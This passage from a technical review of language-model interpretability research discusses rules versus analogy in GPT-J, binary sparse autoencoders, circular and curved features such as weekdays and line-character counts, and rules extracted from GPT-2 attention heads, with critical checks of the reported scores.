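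### Analogy in word formation

Hofmann and colleagues avoided the problem of regular grammar by studying an irregular part of English, the nouns formed from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", none of which occurs in the training data of GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. They then compared GPT-J's choice of nouns with the predictions of two simpler models fitted to the same data. One derives rules from the words and applies the most reliable rule that matches. The other stores all the words and chooses the ending whose examples have the greatest total similarity to the new adjective.

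For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule model predicts "-ity", because that is the best rule for words ending in "-tive". GPT-J predicts "-ness", as does the analogy model when it counts every occurrence of a word, because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the data and "manipulativity" 26 times.

Across all the invented adjectives, the analogy model and the better rule model matched GPT-J's choices equally well on "-able" (89%) and "-ish" (99.7%). On "-ous", the analogy model matched 70% and the rule model 66%. On "-ive", they matched 69% and 66%, a difference that was not significant. Analogy has a small lead, but neither model fully explains GPT-J's choices, since guessing would match half of them.

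The other argument concerns real words. If GPT-J formed "selfishness" by rule, its confidence should not depend on how often it had seen that noun. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J favoured the attested noun over its rival more strongly when the noun was frequent, for every prompt and every ending, including the most regular endings. They conclude that GPT-J does not use rules. The result is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual nouns, but training rewards a language model for matching word frequencies, so it would probably show such effects even if it also had a rule for new words.

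People seem to generalise differently from language models. When 22 English speakers judged the invented adjectives, the analogy model that counts each word only once matched their judgements best. GPT-4, released in 2023, matched them on only 44% of the "-ive" words and 40% of the "-ous" words, which was worse than GPT-J. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in syntax. People consistently extended the pattern of active and passive sentences based on form alone, and language models did not generalise in the same way.

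### What a defender of rules can answer

Overlapping weights need not mean overlapping features, because one weight, like a polysemantic neuron, can contribute to many features, and two edits may push it in opposite directions. A model that computes gender and case must still produce the word "der", and all three cells that use "der" may share this last step. The gradient includes every weight that affects the answer, so it also includes the weights used in that step. Spillover may therefore mean that the edit changed how the model chooses the word once a rule has determined the cell. The ten unchanged cells in the training data do not prevent this, because they only train the method to return $h \approx 0$ for their own gradients and do not penalise what the edited model does in those cells.

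In English, some sharing of neurons between words does follow grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, traced the grammatical number of determiners in BERT to two neurons, one for the singular "this" and "that" and one for the plural "these" and "those". But suppressing these neurons mostly shifted probabilities and seldom changed BERT's choice, and Niu and colleagues speak of "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

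New words are better evidence for a rule, since a model cannot have stored their forms. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, gave two small French models, an LSTM and a transformer, invented nouns. Each noun's vector was the average of a masculine and a feminine noun's vectors, such as those of "bracelet" and "bague" (ring). They trained the models on a few sentences that showed the noun's gender in one construction, such as with "le" or "la", and changed only the word vectors. They tested the models on a different construction, such as agreement with an adjective. After a single example, the LSTM chose the right adjective in 96.5% of cases for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. Links between particular nouns and adjectives can't explain this. However, the transformer also changed its vector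 for "le" when "le" was not in the examples, so it may group words that occur together instead of assigning a gender to the noun. Sukumaran and colleagues leave open whether the category is abstract.

Models' behaviour on German gives mixed evidence. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) tested GermanBERT and GermanGPT-2 on sentences where a second noun may cause the verb to take the wrong number. People should make more such errors when that noun follows the ambiguous "die" than when it follows "den". The second noun affected the models about equally after either article, which would be unexpected if they relied heavily on the article's form, though the measurements are noisy. *GRUFF* (2026) finds near-perfect gender agreement for traditional German pronouns but almost none for new gender-neutral ones such as "xier", unless the context supplies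 the pronoun. That looks like memorisation, but a model that learns rules from data would also need examples of "xier".

A model may also combine both kinds of knowledge. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the average vector of a word $i$ in a grammatical class $c$ into four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

For "walk" as a verb, $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is what "walk" has in common as noun and verb, $\beta$ is what it shares with other verbs, and $\gamma$ is specific to "walk" as a verb. All six language models in the study had a $\gamma$ part, which also contained information about the class. But small non-linear networks also developed one when trained on an artificial language where word and class simply added up. It was tiny but detectable in 45% of training runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Traces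 of individual words therefore don't prove that a model lacks a general rule.

A more direct test for German would change the noun's gender in the activations, as researchers have done for number, without changing the weights. If the model follows a rule, a single intervention that makes "Hund" feminine, like "Katze", should turn "den" into "die" and both "dem" and "des" into "der".

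## Features forced to be on or off, and features that lie on curves

The experiments on number and gender swapped or scaled activations without reducing them to two values, so it is still unclear whether a rule that mentions only on and off would discard information the network uses. One test is to build a dictionary whose features can only be on or off and measure how much worse it describes the model. Another is to study quantities, such as position in a line of text, that models seem to represent along a curve.

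### A dictionary without strengths

Many features from SAEs and similar methods are easy to interpret only when strongly active. This weakness motivated *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025). One feature from SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, fires inside Python documentation strings in the top 70% of its activation range. Below that, it also fires on text unrelated to code. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature had the same problem. Since evaluations often concentrate on strong activations, a dictionary could score well even if the exact activation strengths carried uninterpretable information.

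To rule this out, Quirke and colleagues added one step to a top-k SAE. This type of SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero, and the new step replaces every positive value with 1:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e)\big) + \mathbf{b}_d$$

With $k = 2$, the encoder values (2.1, 0.3, 1.4, −0.5) become (2.1, 0, 1.4, 0) and then (1, 0, 1, 0). A feature that is on therefore always contributes the same vector.

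Binarisation makes training difficult because a step function has zero slope on both sides of its threshold, so the gradient gives no indication of how to change the encoder. The usual remedy is a straight-through estimator, which uses the real step to compute the output but the slope of a smooth curve to compute the gradient. Here the curve is the sigmoid, whose slope at $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. This slope is 0.25 at the threshold and 0.0025 at $z = 6$, so training mostly adjusts features that are close to switching. Quirke and colleagues gave the sigmoid a temperature of 2, which made training more stable.

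They built binary SAEs but focused mainly on binary skip-transcoders. A skip-transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through sparse features, plus a linear path $W_{\text{skip}}\mathbf{x}$ from input to output. The linear path carries graded information around the binary features, so even a perfect binary skip-transcoder would not describe the MLP with on/off features alone.

### Better scores per feature, worse predictions

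To score a feature, Quirke and colleagues gave 40 passages on which it fires to the language model Llama 3.1 and asked for a description. Llama then used the description to classify 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. In the "detection" task, it judged whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage, and in the "fuzzing" task, whether it fires on a highlighted token. They scored Llama's answers with F1.

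On SmolLM2-135M, the binary features matched or beat the continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and for every $k$ when each feature counted equally. However, the model's prediction loss rose more when binary transcoders replaced its MLPs than when continuous ones did. The first section proposed a similar test, putting binarised features back into the network, but this one binarises all features together. The extra loss suggests the network uses some of the features' strengths, though the approximate gradient may account for part of the loss. The result doesn't show which features need their strengths, so those for number or gender might not be among them.

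The advantage in interpretability disappeared once Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature fires on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fires on more than 10%. These frequent features tend to have low scores. Suppose nine features score 0.9 and fire on 1% of tokens each, and a tenth scores 0.3 and fires on 50%. The plain average is 0.84, but the weighted average is 0.39. The weighted average is more relevant to an auditor because it describes the features that are on at a typical token.

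For SmolLM2-1.7B, a larger model, the result was different:

| Score (F1) | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, features count equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, features count equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary features keep their advantage here even after weighting. This result comes from a single training run and may not hold up, but it means the loss of the advantage has been shown only for the smaller model.

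All these scores overstate how well the descriptions would work as rules. One binary feature with perfect scores fires on words like "search", "looking" and "quest", but Quirke and colleagues found several instances where it doesn't fire on such words. The test missed them because its negative examples were random passages, which seldom contain a word like "search". The even split between positive and negative passages also inflates precision. If a description matches 90% of the passages that activate a feature and 5% of the others, its precision is 95% on the balanced test, but only 15% on ordinary text if 1% of ordinary passages activate the feature.

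### What a few binary features can predict

Quirke and colleagues also tested how well a classifier using only a few features can detect a concept in a text. The table gives the results for SmolLM2-135M, averaged over three training runs. The GroupMax variant divides the features into $k$ groups and switches on the strongest feature in each group. The last two columns are for transcoders fine-tuned to preserve the model's own predictions.

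| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, GroupMax | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In the paper's table, binary transcoders are worse in layer 0 and better in the other three layers, with or without fine-tuning. The paper's text describes them as worse before fine-tuning and better after it, which the table doesn't support. Binarisation probably didn't cause the poor result in layer 0, because the GroupMax variant is also binary and does as well there as the continuous transcoder. The top-k selection, or the way it was trained, is a more likely cause.

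Knowing whether a feature is on or off is often enough, or more than enough, to detect a concept, even if the network also uses how strongly the feature is active.

### Does polysemanticity move elsewhere?

Quirke and colleagues suspect, but say they cannot prove, that training pushes the information once held in weak activations into the very frequent features. If so, they argue, polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, because it reappears elsewhere when removed. They connect this to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the mind is not built from logical atoms. They don't recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes.

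The frequent features could have a more ordinary explanation. Suppose a layer represents a quantity that varies from token to token, such as how formal the text is. A binary dictionary can only approximate it with several features, and one of them might be active whenever the quantity is above its median, which is true for half of all tokens. This feature would not be polysemantic, because it would carry part of a single number, but a description based on example passages would probably fail to identify it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues, for ordinary SAEs, that features active on more than 10% of tokens are not merely faults of training. Deciding between the explanations would require tracing what a continuous feature's weak activations turn into when the dictionary becomes binary, which Quirke and colleagues did not do.

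An auditor can't ignore features with low scores. Quirke and colleagues sorted the binary features of layer 9 by score, divided them into groups with roughly equal numbers of activations, and removed one group at a time. Nearly all groups had the same effect on the model's predictions, and only two, both with very high scores, had a larger effect.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, binarised features for a different reason. They wanted to penalise frequent features, and entropy is easy to compute when a feature has only two values. If $p_i$ is the share of activation vectors in a training batch on which feature $i$ is on, their penalty includes:

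$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that is on in 1% of cases adds 0.07 to the first penalty term, and one that is on in half of them adds 0.5. A second term penalises features that vary together. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, the binary autoencoder had 3,882 features with an interpretable description, compared with 2,540 for a top-k SAE, with similar reconstruction error. But its average interpretability was lower, at 0.36 against 0.44, which Cho and colleagues attribute to complex features that are hard to put into words. They also report that their method avoids frequent features, which would count against the idea that it only moves the problem elsewhere. However, they count a feature as active when it departs from its own average. A feature that is on for almost every token therefore counts as inactive while it is on, so their count may miss some frequent features.

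Cho and colleagues' other experiment supports the ordinary explanation. They let groups of up to four binary units jointly encode one number, so that a feature has up to 16 levels instead of two, and kept the number of features in the dictionary the same. With four bits instead of one, the reconstruction error in layer 11 fell from 0.0110 to 0.0066, and the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. They interpret this to mean that a one-bit dictionary splits continuous properties into several binary features, and that more bits merge them again. Such splitting would make the features harder to read as rules, because one graded property would turn into several conditions, none of which has a natural description.

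An older approach builds on-or-off features into the model itself. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned networks so that hidden layers pass on a sum of $k$ vectors (codes) from a fixed list (the codebook). The network picks the $k$ codes closest in direction to the original activation, and each code is either in the sum or not. A codebook's output consists entirely of codes, so it has no error term $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ that a rule could omit. But the fine-tuned network is a different model, so its rules would describe the original only to the extent that the two behave alike.

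### Days of the week on a circle

Some properties have more than two ordered values. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked when such a property needs several dimensions that can't be separated. By their definition, a multi-dimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and "poodle" and "beagle" might never occur together, so neither pair would count as a true two-dimensional feature. A circle does not split in either way, because the horizontal position of a point limits its vertical position.

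To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year appeared in order around circles. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles to compute with days and months.

A circle suits this task because adding days becomes a rotation. If Monday is at 0° and each day is a seventh of a turn further, adding two days means turning by 103°. Thresholding the two coordinates destroys this arrangement:

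| Day | Horizontal | Vertical | 1 if positive, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1, 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1, 1 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0, 1 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 0, 1 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 0, 0 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 0, 0 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 1, 0 |

With only four patterns for seven days, Wednesday and Thursday have the same pattern and can't be distinguished. A dictionary with one binary feature per day would avoid this problem, provided that nothing meaningful lies between the days. Engels and colleagues thought that there were meaningful positions between them. In Mistral 7B, mentioning an early hour moved the representation of a day towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour moved it towards the next.

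Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) challenge this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activation along it in equal steps. When they did this in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also measured how strongly a tiny change in the layer-2 activation affects layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the insensitive regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. Part of the pattern comes from the seven weekday names in the vocabulary, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those names from the output.

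The gaps between the days also seem to be empty. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount to clock times. Moving a day along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it off the circle, along the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

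This result makes weekdays one of the better candidates for a rule, even though they are the standard example of a curve. A condition such as "the day is Wednesday" would lose little in the early layers. It might still omit how confident the model is, because when Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that were uncertain between two days, the activation moved mainly along the spokes rather than between them. That is consistent with Boleda's view that discreteness comes in degrees. Moving the activation in layer 28, close to the output, changed the predictions more smoothly, so the same property can look discrete or continuous depending on the layer where a researcher intervenes.

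### Counting characters to the end of a line

A count has too many values for a feature that is only on or off. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To put the line break in the right place, the model needs the number of characters already on the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. None of these numbers is in the input, which consists of tokens of different lengths.

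The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters so far. Each responds to a range of counts, rising to a peak and falling again. The ranges widen as the count grows, and they overlap, so that two features are active together for most counts. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. The ten features lie along this curve, and combining neighbouring features reproduces the points between them.

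One of these features fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The table shows the effect of applying a threshold to them. For simplicity, it assumes that each feature's strength rises linearly to 1 in the middle of its range, then falls linearly to 0. The line width is 55 characters, and the next word needs six, including the space.

| Characters so far | Feature A (35–55) | Feature B (45–65) | On/off reading | Does the word fit? |
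|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.9 | 0.1 | on, on | Yes |
| 49 | 0.6 | 0.4 | on, on | Yes |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | on, on | No |
| 54 | 0.1 | 0.9 | on, on | No |

With the strengths, the count is 45 + 10 × B, which gives the right answer in every row. Without them, all counts from 46 to 54 look the same, and no rule about A and B can place the line break correctly. A higher threshold would help in this example but would move the problem to other counts and widths.

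Forcing the features to be on or off would lose somewhat less information in the model itself than the example suggests, because classifiers trained on its activations after layer 1 are already off by about 5 characters. But ten features that mostly fire in neighbouring pairs give at most 10 to 20 on/off patterns for 150 counts, which would add to the error.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve. They took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for its count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions affected whether the model broke the line. Removing these dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. As in Solinsky and Pakhomov's swaps, the new values came from ordinary text.

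The model stores the character count on a curve, but a linear probe would have suggested that it stores one number, because a straight-line fit to the activations predicts the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$). A single direction would have to fit 150 values between very small and very large strengths, and the model could not rotate it to compare the count with the line width. An attention head makes this comparison by rotating the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It then attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads give a better estimate of the characters left.

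The last step is close to the rule "if the next word is longer than the space left, break the line". The number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The rule has only two outcomes, but its condition compares two quantities, and replacing them with a list of on/off features would lose precision. The boundary that the researchers computed from average activations predicts real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning it has a 91% chance of ranking a randomly chosen break above a randomly chosen non-break.

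The rule also has exceptions that an auditor would not think to test without knowing about the attention heads that do the counting. In code diffs, the characters "@@" mark a position after which a count may have to start. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, some counting heads attended to it instead of the previous line break, which disrupted the prediction. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

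T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the work on openly available models and found features with the same hill-shaped response. The automatic descriptions of these features often left out their role in counting. A description based on example passages would probably mention line breaks or prose, since nothing in a passage marks its 50th character.

### Features that have to be read together

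When several features together represent one quantity, a reader first has to know which ones belong together, and SAE training does not keep these groups small. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B all spread curves for properties such as temperature, colour and year over more features than the curves have dimensions. On the curve for years, some features respond to the last digit and fire once per decade, while others respond to the decade. Adding to one such feature pushes the activation off the curve, which may be one reason interventions on single SAE features often fail.

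In theory, the problem could get much worse with larger dictionaries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) simulates an SAE given many on/off features and one very common curve. Each additional feature on the curve reduces the error a little further, so a dictionary with room for 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct properties. Gurnee and colleagues saw no sign of this for character counts, where dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way.

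Bhalla and colleagues' method for finding the groups uses only on and off states. They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit the model:

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature fires in general, and $J_{ij}$ for how two features influence each other beyond that. $J_{ij}$ is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, as features for distant parts of a curve do. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, this method grouped the features better than comparing their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done. The test covered only three features per property, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. Still, even for graded quantities, on and off states can show which features to read together, though the position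 on the curve depends on how strongly the features fire.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom had earlier grouped SAE features by how often they fire on the same token, and found groups of both kinds. In Gemma-2-2b, one group fires on the word "of" after an expression of quantity. One of its features stands for "some of" and another for "all of". Both features fire on "many of" and "almost all of", but the first is stronger on "many of" and the second is stronger on "almost all of". A rule based only on whether both features are on would treat the two phrases alike.

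In GPT-2 small, by contrast, on and off states mostly suffice to describe a group of eight weekday features. Seven of them each stand for one day. The eighth fires together with any of the other seven when the day has no space before it, though it looks like a second feature for Tuesday when examined alone. A similar group contains a grammatical number feature, which separates "German" from "Germans" and does the same for other nationalities. Someone examining features one at a time could easily mislabel it, and the rule for reading it needs two conditions, one for the nationality and one for the number. Such rules may not carry over to larger SAEs, where Clarke and colleagues found that the groups are smaller and rarer.

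## Rules extracted from attention features in GPT-2 small

To read a feature as a rule, we also need a short condition that predicts when it is active, whether the feature has two values or many. Researchers usually look for this condition by reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Such passages can't show what keeps the feature off, and two people may describe them differently. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead computed conditions from the weights of the attention heads in GPT-2 small. Attention is a useful place to try this because Solinsky and Pakhomov could read "plural" from features in Pythia but could not explain how a head finds the subject.

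### How input features determine an output feature

In symbols, an attention head's output for token $t$ is:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V \mathbf{x}_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K \mathbf{x}_i)}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(\mathbf{x}_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K \mathbf{x}_j)}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is token $i$'s input vector to the layer, and $a_{t,i}$ is the share of token $t$'s attention that goes to token $i$. The learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head attends: $W_Q$ produces the query from token $t$, and $W_K$ produces the key from token $i$. A third matrix, $W_V$, determines what the head copies.

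Friedman and colleagues used one SAE for the vectors that enter the layer and another for the head's output. The first SAE rewrites $\mathbf{x}_i$ as a sum of features with strengths $f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_k$. In the second, a feature with encoder vector $\mathbf{u}$ has the strength $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{y}_t \cdot \mathbf{u})$. Substituting the input features into this expression gives:

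$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{y}_t\cdot\mathbf{u}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i\le t}\sum_k a_{t,i}\, f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\, \underbrace{\mathbf{d}_k^\top W_V^\top \mathbf{u}}_{V(k)}\Big)$$

The same substitution in the attention weights gives:

$$a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(\mathbf{x}_t)\, f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\, \underbrace{\mathbf{d}_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K \mathbf{d}_k}_{A(q,k)}\Big)$$

The value score $V(k)$ measures how much input feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to a token with that feature. The attention score $A(q,k)$ measures how strongly a token with feature $q$ attends to a token with feature $k$. Both scores can be computed once from the weights because neither depends on the text. The formulas leave out the first SAE's error and the fixed offsets of both SAEs.

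If $V(k)$ and $A(q,k)$ are both high, the output feature $u$ should be active whenever a token with feature $k$ comes before a token with feature $q$, with any words in between. This is a skip-gram rule, which the paper writes as "[k] … [q] → u". In its made-up example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English".

An absence rule arises when the token with $q$ also attends strongly to another feature, $k'$, whose value score is negative. In the example, $k'$ is "Montreal", which suppresses "English".

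A counting rule arises because a head's attention always adds up to 1, so different keys compete for it. Suppose feature $k$ occurs on $n$ earlier tokens and $k'$ on $n'$, all with the same strength, and the exponents in the attention formula are $s$ and $s'$. The output feature is then active if:

$$n\, e^{s}\, V(k) > n'\, e^{s'}\, |V(k')|$$

If the two features attract equal attention and have opposite value scores of the same size, the condition reduces to $n > n'$. "English" would be favored if cities like Toronto and Vancouver appeared more often than Montreal.

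The real rules end in an output feature rather than a word like "English", and Friedman and colleagues assign no words to these features. They also did not alter the features to see how GPT-2's predictions change. The rules therefore predict when an output feature is active, but not what the model then writes.

### "If … then", and URLs without "twitter"

One output feature, u, in the first head of the first layer is active on the word "then" in "If that's his attitude, then" and "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then". The strongest key feature represents "If", with a value score of 0.139. The query feature that attends to it most represents "then", with an attention score of 0.132. At "then", the head attends to "If" and copies information that activates u. The rule is "[If] … [then] → u", and this pair of key and query features accounts for most of the behaviour in these examples.

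Rules in the first layer are the easiest to read because each input vector depends only on the token and its position, so a feature corresponds directly to particular tokens. Still, not every line makes sense. The second key for this feature is "Both", which the example passages do not suggest. Its strongest partners are a word fragment, "én", and what appear to be features for positions 69 and 81. The test passages had only 64 tokens, so these two position features were probably never active.

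Another feature of the same head is active on "com" at the end of web addresses. The key is "://", with a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. But the feature stays off if the address contains "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is −0.007, which barely lowers the output, but its attention score is 0.097, higher than that of "://".

Suppose the features for "com", "://" and "twitter" all have a strength of 10, and other tokens receive almost no attention. The exponent is then 10 × 10 × 0.079 = 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter".

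| | Without "twitter" | With "twitter" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "://" | almost 100% | 14% |
| Attention to "twitter" | – | 86% |
| Contribution of "://" | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| Contribution of "twitter" | – | −0.06 |
| Sum | 1.19 | 0.11 |

Nearly all of the drop occurs because "twitter" draws the head's attention away from "://". The SAE's offset, which the formulas omit, can then reduce the small remainder to zero. Any other word that drew as much attention would have almost the same effect. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would label this feature "end of a web address" and would have no reason to suspect the exception.

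The paper gives only a few isolated examples of counting rules. One feature in the first layer is active on the word "games", and more strongly if the word has already occurred. Its strength is 0.79 in a passage with four occurrences, 0.63 in one with three, and 0.58 and 0.51 in two passages with two. An attention head can produce this pattern by dividing its attention between the word and the marker at the start of the text. If each occurrence and the marker receive equal attention, $n$ occurrences together receive $n/(n+1)$ of it, which is 67% for two, 75% for three and 80% for four. This share increases by less with each occurrence and has no sharp jump, so a rule such as "at least three" would depend on a threshold that the network itself may not have.

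### How common absence rules are

The paper gives several figures for how many features have absence rules or distractors. The abstract reports absence rules in over a fourth of the features in the first layer. The introduction reports a distractor (a feature like "twitter") for over a third of skip-gram features, also in the first layer. The results section reports one for the majority of skip-gram features, which seems to refer to the whole model. In the appendix's plot, the share grows towards the higher layers, so a minority in the first layer is compatible with a majority overall. The two first-layer figures are also compatible, since a share above a third is above a fourth, but the paper does not explain why they differ. The appendix chooses the main pair of features by the product of the two scores, whereas the main text takes the highest value score first, which can change the count.

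All of these figures come from the weights, and the criterion for a distractor is easy to meet. A feature counts as a distractor if it attracts more attention than the main key and has a negative value score, however small. The input dictionary contains 24,576 candidates. If five of them attract more attention than the main key, and value scores are negative half the time, the chance of finding at least one distractor is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%. Finding distractors in a majority of cases is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 relies on exceptions.

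The evidence from text is more modest. Among passages that match a skip-gram rule, 5 to 25% also contain the distractor, and the output feature is weaker in these passages on average. When Friedman and colleagues added copies of the distractor to the start of passages that matched a first-layer rule, the feature weakened with more copies, but its average strength stayed at about 0.3 or above. Distractors thus usually weaken a feature without switching it off, so "unless the text contains this word" overstates their effect. The paper reports no comparison with a neutral word, so part of the drop might come from making the passage longer.

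### Extracting the rules and testing them

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 604 million possible query-key pairs. To reduce this number, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. One ranking uses the product of the two scores, and the other uses gradients on a small set of examples to estimate how much each pair matters to the output feature. The final condition joins the best pairs with "or", so the feature should be on if any pair matches.

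The researchers trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and sampled 100 features per head. According to the paper's main text, they used the 100 passages with the highest activations for each feature and 100 random passages with zero activation, half for training and half for evaluation. The appendix instead gives 150 of each, split into three parts. Both descriptions leave about 50 positive and 50 negative examples per feature for the final test.

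The paper plots the scores for 10 to 1,000 pairs per feature, and the approximation improves with more pairs. The gradient ranking reaches a higher recall with fewer pairs than the weight ranking, but has lower precision. Average F1 ranges from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the number of pairs. Higher layers generally score worse and need more pairs. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well.

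That conclusion should be checked against a baseline. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a rule that always predicts "on" has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.67, only slightly below 0.7.

Leaving weak activations out of the test mainly inflates recall. The strongest activations are likely to come from the clearest matches, such as "If" and "then" in one sentence, while weaker ones may depend on pairs far down the list or on several small contributions at once. The SAE counts any strength above zero as active, so the rule should predict the weak activations too.

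The balanced test overstates precision, as it did for Quirke and colleagues' binary features, because a feature is usually off on far more than half of the tokens in ordinary text. The negative examples were also easy, because they were random positions in random passages. A good test of "[If] … [then]" would include many uses of "then" on which the feature is off. In their appendix, Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the missing weak activations and the lack of difficult negatives. They also set precision to 1 whenever a rule makes no positive prediction, which favours very short lists.

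The number of false alarms should also grow with passage length, because a skip-gram rule matches if the key occurs anywhere before the query and ignores competition for attention. In 64 tokens, "If" and "then" usually belong together, but in a text of 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can process, almost every "then" will have some "If" before it. Each additional pair can only add more false alarms.

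### Neuron to Graph, a forerunner

The idea of scoring rules against activations comes from *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which studied MLP neurons in a six-layer transformer. The researchers started from passages on which a neuron fires strongly and removed earlier text as long as the neuron kept at least half of its activation. They then masked each remaining token to find which ones mattered, and used a second language model to suggest substitutes for those. If a substitute also made the neuron fire, they added it to the rule. For one neuron, the resulting rule is a graph that matches "except" after certain words, such as "everyone".

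They built each graph from ten passages and tested it on ten others. They counted a neuron as on when its activation was above half of its maximum. They compared each graph with a table of the tokens on which the neuron had fired in the first ten passages.

| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the token table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
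| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

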